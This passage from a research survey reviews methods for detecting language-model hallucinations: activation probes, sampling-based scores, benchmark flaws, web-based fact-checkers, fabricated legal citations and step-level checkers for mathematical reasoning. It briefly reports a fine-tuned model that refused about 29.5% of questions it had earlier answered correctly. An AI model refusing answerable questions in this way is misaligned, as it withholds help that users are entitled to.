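Changing the language can reduce a probe's performance more than changing the subject. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four models the same factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but not in the other three languages. The researchers trained probes on attention scores, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier tokens. On questions about capitals, probes trained in English had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English and only about 0.52 in Urdu. Probes trained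 on Urdu scored 0.70 in Urdu, and those trained on all five languages scored 0.67, so the activations do carry a signal in Urdu, but detecting it requires training the probe on Urdu examples.

### Marking invented names in long answers

A single score for a whole answer is of limited use when a long answer mixes true and false details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score every token as the model writes it. They look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear first and last token, whereas a claim can spread across a sentence.

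Claude 4 Sonnet identified the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence of them, and labelled those it could not support as hallucinated. In a check of 50 entities, a human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the system detected 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The probes were therefore trained on noisy labels, and the main tests used labels from the same system.

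The probe is a logistic regression applied to each token's hidden state, close to the top of the model, and an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Taking the highest is sensible because an error can sit in one place. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers, so that the hidden states themselves become more informative. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

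| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no medical conversations from that test and no mathematics. Training on long answers mattered, because probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text, while probes trained only on long text scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia.

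The mathematics result is surprising, since a wrong solution need not contain an invented name. Obeso and colleagues take it as a sign that the probes learned something broader about correctness. Solution length could explain part of the result, because they scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. A long solution has more chances to score high, and hard problems often need long solutions. The probes' advantage over sampling also depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the simple probe scored 0.845 on mathematics, slightly below the 0.852 for semantic entropy, which relies on sampling, though the probe with adapters reached 0.88.

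A probe trained on one model could also find invented entities in text written by another, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' cross-model results. Much of the signal seems to depend on whether the model reading the text has learned anything that supports the name, rather than on traces of how the writing model produced it. Probes on larger models detected invented entities better, as expected if knowledge matters, but they also had more adapter parameters to train.

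The researchers say the probes are not reliable enough for production use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine entities, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. If one entity in ten is invented, 44% of the flagged entities would actually be invented. In a question-answering trial, the system stopped and answered "I don't know" whenever a token scored too high, but reducing errors meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The method also misses false links between real things. For example, the false claim "Sotorasib blocks KRAS G12D" contains no invented entity, because the drug and the mutation are both real.

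### Do activations show truth or only recall?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling a learned association, and that recall can produce false statements as well as true ones. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as correct. The same association can lead the model to say that he was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu. Obama actually taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the argument works equally well with any true sentence linking him to the city.

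A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person may invent an answer. For example, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". No stored fact about her produced that answer, so the model's hidden states may differ from its hidden states when it recalls a fact.

Cheang and colleagues sort errors into these two kinds using an account of how models recall facts. In the early layers, the hidden states of the subject's tokens ("Barack Obama") gather information about the subject. In the middle layers, attention carries that information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the requested attribute.

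The sorting test blocks the attention that carries information about Obama from the subject's tokens to the end of the prompt. The researchers measure how much this changes the model's next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the change for a wrong answer is larger than the average for correct answers, they call it an *associated hallucination*, because it depended heavily on the subject. Any other wrong answer is an *unassociated hallucination*.

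Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 prompts and got 3,506 right. Of its errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. Associated errors were more common when the subject was well known. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For those with the most views, the figures were 14% and 34%. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors will be a larger share of the mistakes they see.

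For each kind of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two measures that need no hidden states. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention from the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
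| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five detectors scored from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors and from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. A count of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, which contains no information about the answer, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. A probe could therefore reach a high score largely by detecting that a subject is obscure. Results for a Mistral model followed the same pattern, with the probe on the last token scoring 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

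Part of the gap comes from how the errors were sorted. The blocking test selects errors that the model processes much as it processes correct answers, so a detector that relies on this processing will inevitably have trouble telling them apart. But the resemblance extended beyond attention, since disturbing the hidden states of the subject or the last token also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. The cut-off is also debatable. It is an average, so some correct answers fall below it, and some errors labelled unassociated probably rest on weaker associations.

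The evidence supports the paper's more cautious wording, that hidden states *mainly* reflect recall. Activations may still contain some information about truth, since a score of 0.69 is well above chance and Tan and colleagues' probe reached 0.79 on self-consistent errors, which probably overlap with associated ones. The evidence covers only short factual completions by two open-weight models, and a larger training set or a more elaborate classifier might reveal a stronger signal.

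Cheang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn to refuse instead of making each kind of error. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new unassociated cases, but after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new associated cases. The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly and 28% of those on which it had made associated errors. Because these rates were almost identical, its refusals did not help a user tell a well-known fact from a false association.

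### Labels that favour long answers

A detector's score also depends on how answers are labelled as wrong. Many researchers have used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. They typically count an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", a long, accurate paragraph about Paris shares only one word with it and is counted as hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* examines how this labelling affects published results.

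In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three annotators graded 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to real Google queries. Their verdicts matched those of a GPT-4o-mini grader (agreement score 0.72) much better than those of ROUGE (0.14). The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two automatic methods disagreed, so ROUGE would do less badly on ordinary answers.

Changing the labels changed the detectors' scores. On the Google queries, perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer's tokens are on average, had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on the same answers. For a Llama model, however, semantic entropy averaged 0.75 with ROUGE labels and 0.76 with GPT-4o-mini labels.

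Answer length was competitive with the detectors, even with the better labels. When the models had seen five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Eigenscore, which measures how much hidden states vary between samples, scored 0.75 and 0.69. Its scores correlated with answer length at more than 0.8 for both models, so it may have been largely measuring length.

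Length can be a legitimate clue because wrong answers in these tests tended to be longer, but an instruction to be brief could remove it. The paper covers detectors that need no labelled training data, so it does not show that trained probes have the same weakness. A probe trained on ROUGE labels could still learn to rely on length, however, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* also graded its short answers by word overlap.

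### Tests that give the answer away

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six datasets, using twelve open-weight models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B is the only model it tests with every method. It tests the other eleven with a handful of methods on two of the datasets.

Four of the datasets, including the widely used HaluEval, put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. To test how well hallucinations can be detected from this text alone, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. It achieved an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without using any activations. Access to the reference answer, normally an unfair advantage, is fair here because the probed model's prompt also contains it.

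DRIFT, the paper's own probe, uses the differences between hidden states at four layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the original format and 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. This drop is stronger evidence of a faulty test than the baseline alone, because it compares the same method with and without the leak. Not every method benefited from the leak. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval even with both answers in the prompt, and many other methods scored within a few hundredths of that.

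The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, do not put a reference answer in the prompt. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers, scored 0.54 with the 70B model. The supervised probes did well, but wording may explain part of their scores here too. The paper describes its word-comparison baseline as near 0.50 on datasets of this type, but its results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. If the table is right, the probes' advantage over wording alone is about 0.14.

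On RAGTruth, by contrast, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is no better than guessing. But their results table gives 0.39 for a method called PRISM and 0.78 for a method that measures how much a model's activations vary across ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is correct, the claim that no method works on RAGTruth is false. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

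### Who wrote the answers?

*RAGTruth* (2024) is a collection of nearly 18,000 responses that models wrote from supplied documents, in which human annotators marked the hallucinated words. A detector tested on it must therefore judge whether the documents support a statement, rather than whether the statement fits what the model has learned.

Six older models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, generated these responses, and none of them is among PARALLAX's twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fed 500 existing responses through Llama-3.3-70B and recorded its hidden states. Their null result therefore applies to a model processing another model's answer. It leaves open whether Llama 2's activations would have revealed an unsupported statement while Llama 2 was generating it.

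The same limit applies to the good scores on HaluBench. Its labels belong to existing responses, so all twelve models read the same texts, and the probes detected errors without access to the models that wrote them. Obeso and colleagues' transfer results also show that probes on one model's activations can often detect another model's inventions. But detecting an invented name depends on learned knowledge, while checking groundedness requires comparing the response with the document.

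Another reason to be careful with the RAGTruth result is that it may reflect a problem with the sample or the set-up. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in the question-answering part of the collection, hallucinations appeared in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of those by the smallest Llama 2 model. If the 500 responses included all six models, a probe could have beaten chance just by learning to recognise GPT-4's style. Scores near 0.5 suggest that the trained probes did not pick up even this easy clue.

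Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, come closer to testing the activations of the model that wrote the answer. They run each of four open-weight models on responses that the same model wrote. Their method replaces the supplied document with random ones and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. A small change suggests that the model was not using the document. The method also measures how late in the model's layers the next-token prediction settles, and they treat later settling as a sign that the model is drawing on learned knowledge. A response is suspect when the document has little influence and learned knowledge has a lot.

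On HalluRAG, another set of responses based on documents, this method had an AUROC above 0.9 for every model. This is evidence against the general claim that internal signals cannot reveal ungrounded answers. But it does not show that a probe on a single hidden state can detect them, because much of the method's information comes from changing the document and measuring the effect, which such a probe does not do.

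## How are claims checked against outside evidence?

Repeated sampling and probes both rely on what a model has learned, so neither can settle whether a claim is true. The direct way to find out is to look the claim up. Outside evidence can expose an error that the model makes every time. It can also show whether a document supports a statement, which internal signals detect less reliably. Software can now check long answers this way, but only if the evidence exists and the software finds it and reads it correctly.

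### From a paragraph to a score

Most automated fact-checkers follow the same five steps.

1. **Splitting.** A language model divides the text into atomic claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own.
2. **Restoring context.** The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It blocks KRAS G12D" becomes "Sotorasib blocks KRAS G12D".
3. **Retrieval.** A program searches a reference collection or the web for relevant text.
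4. **Judging.** A language model, known as the judge, compares each claim with the retrieved text and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. **Aggregation.** The program combines the labels into a score for the whole text.

The usual score is factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims.

Suppose a model writes: "Sotorasib treats some lung cancers. Patients take it as a tablet. It blocks KRAS G12D. US regulators approved it in 2021, and its chemists nicknamed it 'the key'."

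| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Sotorasib treats some lung cancers. | Supported |
| Patients take sotorasib as a tablet. | Supported |
| Sotorasib blocks KRAS G12D. | Contradicted |
| US regulators approved sotorasib in 2021. | Supported |
| The chemists who developed sotorasib nicknamed it "the key". | Unverifiable |

Three of the five claims are supported, so the factual precision is 60%. Another checker could judge the facts the same way and still report a different score. If it left out unverifiable claims, it would report three out of four, or 75%. Splitting the text differently also changes the score. If the splitter divides the third claim into "Sotorasib blocks KRAS" (supported) and "The form of KRAS it blocks is G12D" (contradicted), the score becomes four out of six, or 67%.

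Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model that wrote only a single correct sentence would score 100%. Researchers therefore often report recall as well, which is the share of the facts that should be in an answer that the model included.

### Reading the sources instead of the search results

The method became popular with FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. They scored biographies by the share of atomic claims that Wikipedia supported. In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). For each claim, a model writes five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

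*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes the main weakness of SAFE, the checker that most researchers still used at the time. SAFE relies on a search service that returns short snippets, not whole pages. A true claim can look unsupported because the evidence is in a table or footnote, and a false one can pass because a snippet is ambiguous. The questions released with SAFE have also become too easy. They cover well-documented topics, and GPT-5 models have reached hallucination rates of around 1% on them without searching the web.

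Fan and colleagues built a program that checks claims by opening the sources. A planning model searches for up to five rounds and stops once it has enough evidence. In each round it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. The program then selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5-mini gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and on whether it supports the claim. If the program can't reach a verdict, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

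Checking an answer against a user-supplied document requires no search, but the judge still has to interpret the document correctly. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a language-model judge that uses a collection of human-annotated hallucinations. Researchers at the company Vectara introduced it because existing detectors had limitations, and they use it to rank models on summarizing, answering questions and describing data.

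### Groundedness and truth

A source can support a statement that is false. Suppose a hospital leaflet misprints sotorasib's target as KRAS G12D, and a model asked to summarise the leaflet writes that sotorasib blocks KRAS G12D. The statement is grounded because it matches the leaflet, but it is wrong because the drug blocks KRAS G12C. A model can also make a true statement that its citation doesn't support, for example by writing that sotorasib blocks KRAS G12C and citing a survey of smoking habits that never mentions the drug.

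Vectara's rankings measure groundedness, so the summary of the misprinted leaflet would pass. SAFE comes closer to measuring truth, because it compares each claim with web search results and ignores the model's citations. It would probably reject the summary and accept the badly cited statement.

Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output supported by neither the model's learned knowledge nor the documents it was given. Unlike this report's definition, theirs excludes reasoning errors such as 1+1=3. Outsiders can't easily check what a model learned in training, so Fan and colleagues have models cite a source for each factual claim, and then they test each citation. In one example, a model described SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited a real paper and gave its details correctly, but that paper specifies that the answers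 should not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination.

This test also counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination. A 60% hallucination rate on HalluHard therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the model's claims are false.

### Errors in splitting, searching and judging

Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove the context that makes a claim correct. For example, if a program defines its own function and then calls it, the call is correct, but a web search for that function alone finds nothing. Fan and colleagues encountered this problem, so they have the judge read each coding answer whole.

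Splitting can also discard the links between claims. The earlier invalid argument from smoking and lung cancer to KRAS G12C would have a factual precision of 100%, because each of its claims is true on its own. Some claims never reach the judge. For legal answers, HalluHard instructs the splitter to skip hedged statements and any claim without a citation, so an invented detail with no citation is not counted.

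When a search finds no evidence for a claim, the model may have invented the claim, or the evidence may be somewhere the program can't reach. Fan and colleagues excluded Gemini models with web search from their results because the judge could not open the links those models returned. For legal claims, a blocked website does not count against the model, but a citation too vague to identify one exact authority does. Both rules are defensible, and each affects the final rate.

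The judge can misread the text even when it is the right one. To measure this, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often they agreed with each other, and how often three automatic judges agreed with the labels the two settled on.

| Comparison | Does the cited source exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
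|---|---|---|
| One human with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three judges were better at confirming that a source exists than at deciding whether it supports a claim. On support, HalluHard's judge disagreed with the humans about 12% of the time and SAFE about 18%. That gap is only seven or eight claims, so the ranking is uncertain. The HalluHard judge cost about a third as much to run as the OpenAI one.

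An error rate of 12% matters much more when hallucinations are rare. If a judge mislabels a share *e* of both good and bad claims, and the true hallucination rate is *b*, the measured rate will be

b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e.

If *e* is 12%, a true hallucination rate of 60% is measured as 58%, which is close enough for most purposes, but 30% is measured as 35%, and 5% as 16%. Real judges probably don't err equally in both directions, but the problem remains. A judge of this quality can rank models that hallucinate often but would struggle to show that a model hallucinates only rarely.

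### How often do cited claims fail?

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier test of legal research tools, and the rest resemble questions from past California bar exams. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, so they cover both obscure and famous work. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

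A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three non-coding subjects and checked five randomly chosen claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per subject. In coding, they measured the share of answers that contained an invented package, import or function call.

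These are the hallucination rates for the two models that they tested both with and without web search:

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
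| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Without search, the models' averages ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. Search cut the average in half for Opus and by less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law and Opus slightly worse on coding, though both changes are small enough to be chance.

Search eliminated most of the bad references. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But many of the real sources still didn't support what the models wrote. The share of claims with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from their search results, and many papers are available mainly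 as PDFs. GPT cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, so some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read.

The rates rose over the course of a conversation in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. The share was below 10% for most of the models they checked, so repeated references probably explain only part of the rise. The rate fell in coding, perhaps because conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

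Turning on reasoning reduced hallucinations on legal questions for GPT-5.2 but not for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5 stayed at around 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as effort increased, which gave them more opportunities to get one wrong.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about little-known artworks and rarely cited papers, and others about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up. Models were more likely to abstain when the item was fictitious and more likely to invent an answer when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real item leaves a faint trace in the training data, which is enough to prompt a guess. If so, questions about fictitious papers are a poor guide to how a model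 will respond to questions about real but obscure ones.

The models in the table all came out between August and December 2025. GPT-5.2-thinking averaged 11 points lower than GPT-5-thinking, which was released four months earlier, so newer models probably do better than these.

### Invented cases in court

Courts have dealt with both kinds of citation failure. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar decisions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had reported 712.

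An entry generally means that a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It does not necessarily mean that the court punished them. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI contain no errors or contain errors that nobody challenged.

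Checking whether a court case exists is easy. CourtListener, a free archive of court records, has a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. Because the tool doesn't use a language model to judge citations, it avoids the many false alarms that HALLMARK found when models checked references. It can still flag a real case that the archive lacks.

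The lookup can't show whether a real case supports the point that a lawyer cites it for. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, recommends reading a case carefully to catch a misstatement of it. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a case takes a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated it. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a misused case can survive both a citator search and a quick skim, because it often concerns a related area of law.

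Deleting an invented citation leaves the argument that depended on it unsupported. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a revised filing in Oregon omitted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill AI, the court refused to treat this as a correction and called it a cover-up. A checker that only looked up citations would have passed the revised filing.

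Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering reduce the risk of hallucination but don't remove it. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. HalluHard reuses their questions, and about a third of its legal claims failed even when the models could search the web.

Invented cases may be getting rarer, though the decline may be smaller than it looks. Robert reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Those four figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 cases in the database date from before 2026. But the database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions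 since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

*A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that fabricated citations were still the most common type of incident up to December 2025, followed by types including misrepresented precedents and false quotations. The mix may be changing. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

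Charlotin's database probably misses many of these subtler errors, because it includes a case only after a court has noticed something wrong. Opposing lawyers can miss even invented cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, they learned of the fabricated citations only after the court had demanded an explanation for them, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Misstated cases are harder to catch, because the lawyers would have to read each case rather than just search for it.

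## How can a chain of reasoning be checked for validity?

To judge an argument's reasoning, a checker has to read each step together with the steps before it, because looking up every claim doesn't show whether the conclusion follows from them. Most research on this concerns mathematics, where the best language-model checkers now score about 85% on hard proofs, compared with 50% for guessing. Formal proof software is far more reliable, but it checks only what someone has translated into its formal language.

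### Right answers with wrong steps

Ana buys four pens at £3 each and pays with a £20 note, so her change is £8. A model might write any of these solutions:

| Solution | Valid steps? | True premises? | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12, and 20 − 12 = 8. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 × 3 = 14, and 20 − 14 = 8. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pens cost £2 each. 4 × 2 = 8, and 20 − 8 = 12. | Yes | No | No |

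In the second solution, the first step makes the total £2 too high and the second makes the change £2 too high for that total. The errors cancel, so a grader that only compares the final answer with 8 would pass the solution. The steps in the third solution are valid, but they start from a misread price. Philosophers call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true, so only the first solution is sound. Most of the checkers described below look for any kind of wrong step, so they test soundness rather than validity alone. Neither property shows whether the steps led the model to its answer.

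Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite containing a wrong step. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training checked solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to competition problems from MATH, and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Today's models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date, but every model tested made more of these errors on harder problems.

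How a model writes out its working also affects whether its correct answers come from valid reasoning. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), models that wrote down the current state of the problem after every step reached at most 3% of their correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Models that seldom wrote it down tended to reach correct answers through incorrect derivations when the researchers disturbed their reasoning.

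### Scoring each step

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. It is called a reward model because its scores can be used to reward another model for good steps during training. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but misleading. To learn more from each label, the researchers favoured solutions that their best scorer so far had rated highly but whose final answer was wrong.

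After each step, the process reward model estimates the probability *p* that the step is correct. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

P(every step is correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If each of ten steps is given a 98% chance of being correct, the product is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A solution can therefore have almost a one-in-five chance of containing an error even when every step looks nearly certain. Thirty such steps give 55%, so shorter solutions tend to score higher. Small errors in the estimates also have a large effect. If the correct estimate for each step were 99% instead of 98%, the score for thirty steps would be 74%.

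In the main test, a model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the process reward model chose the one with the highest score. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained only on whether final answers were right and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data.

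Human labels are expensive, so many researchers generate labels automatically by Monte Carlo estimation. They have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight attempts per step. In one version, they counted a step as correct if any of the eight succeeded. This measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A model continuing from "4 × 3 = 14" might correct the error and still reach £8, so the wrong step would get a positive label. A weak model might also fail to finish a hard problem from a correct step.

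They compared sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each and testing it in two ways. In the first test, ProcessBench, a checker must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a checker that never finds an error scores 0. In the second test, each model chose the best of eight solutions, and the researchers graded its choice by the final answer.

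| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answer chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model that was worst at finding errors was the best at choosing right answers, though the differences in the last column are small. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three models. Choosing right answers is therefore a poor test of whether a scorer can check reasoning. The 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues reported comes from a test of this kind.

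### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench covers only the first error in a solution because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution wrongly gives the cost of the pens as £14 and then subtracts correctly to get £6, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the subtraction is a correct step. They often disagreed about the first error too. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five experts gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30%, so the benchmark leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

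*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems are open-ended, for example asking for a proof. Annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and marked a step wrong if it lacked proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The weakest checkers approved nearly every step.

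The table below shows some more recent results from *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). The Hard2Verify column covers verdicts on whole solutions, and IMO-GradingBench is a set of Olympiad proofs with human grades. Both use balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones.

| Checker | ProcessBench (F1) | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
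|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on human step labels | 83.0 | 63.1% | 57.0% |

The small Qwen model nearly matches the commercial ones on ProcessBench but does far worse on harder proofs, so ProcessBench no longer distinguishes strong checkers from weak ones. Its labelling rules may be part of the reason scores still fall short of 100. It counts a missing justification as an error only if the omission affects the solution's validity, so a stricter checker will flag steps that the experts accepted. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that this is why their own checker scored only 74.9 on ProcessBench, but they have not tested the idea directly.

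A checker can also flag the right step without identifying what is wrong with it. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a checker correctly named the second step of a solution to a handshake-counting problem as the error, but then changed the answer to 22 instead of 12. The paper therefore gives credit only if the checker also supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution.

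### Grading whole proofs

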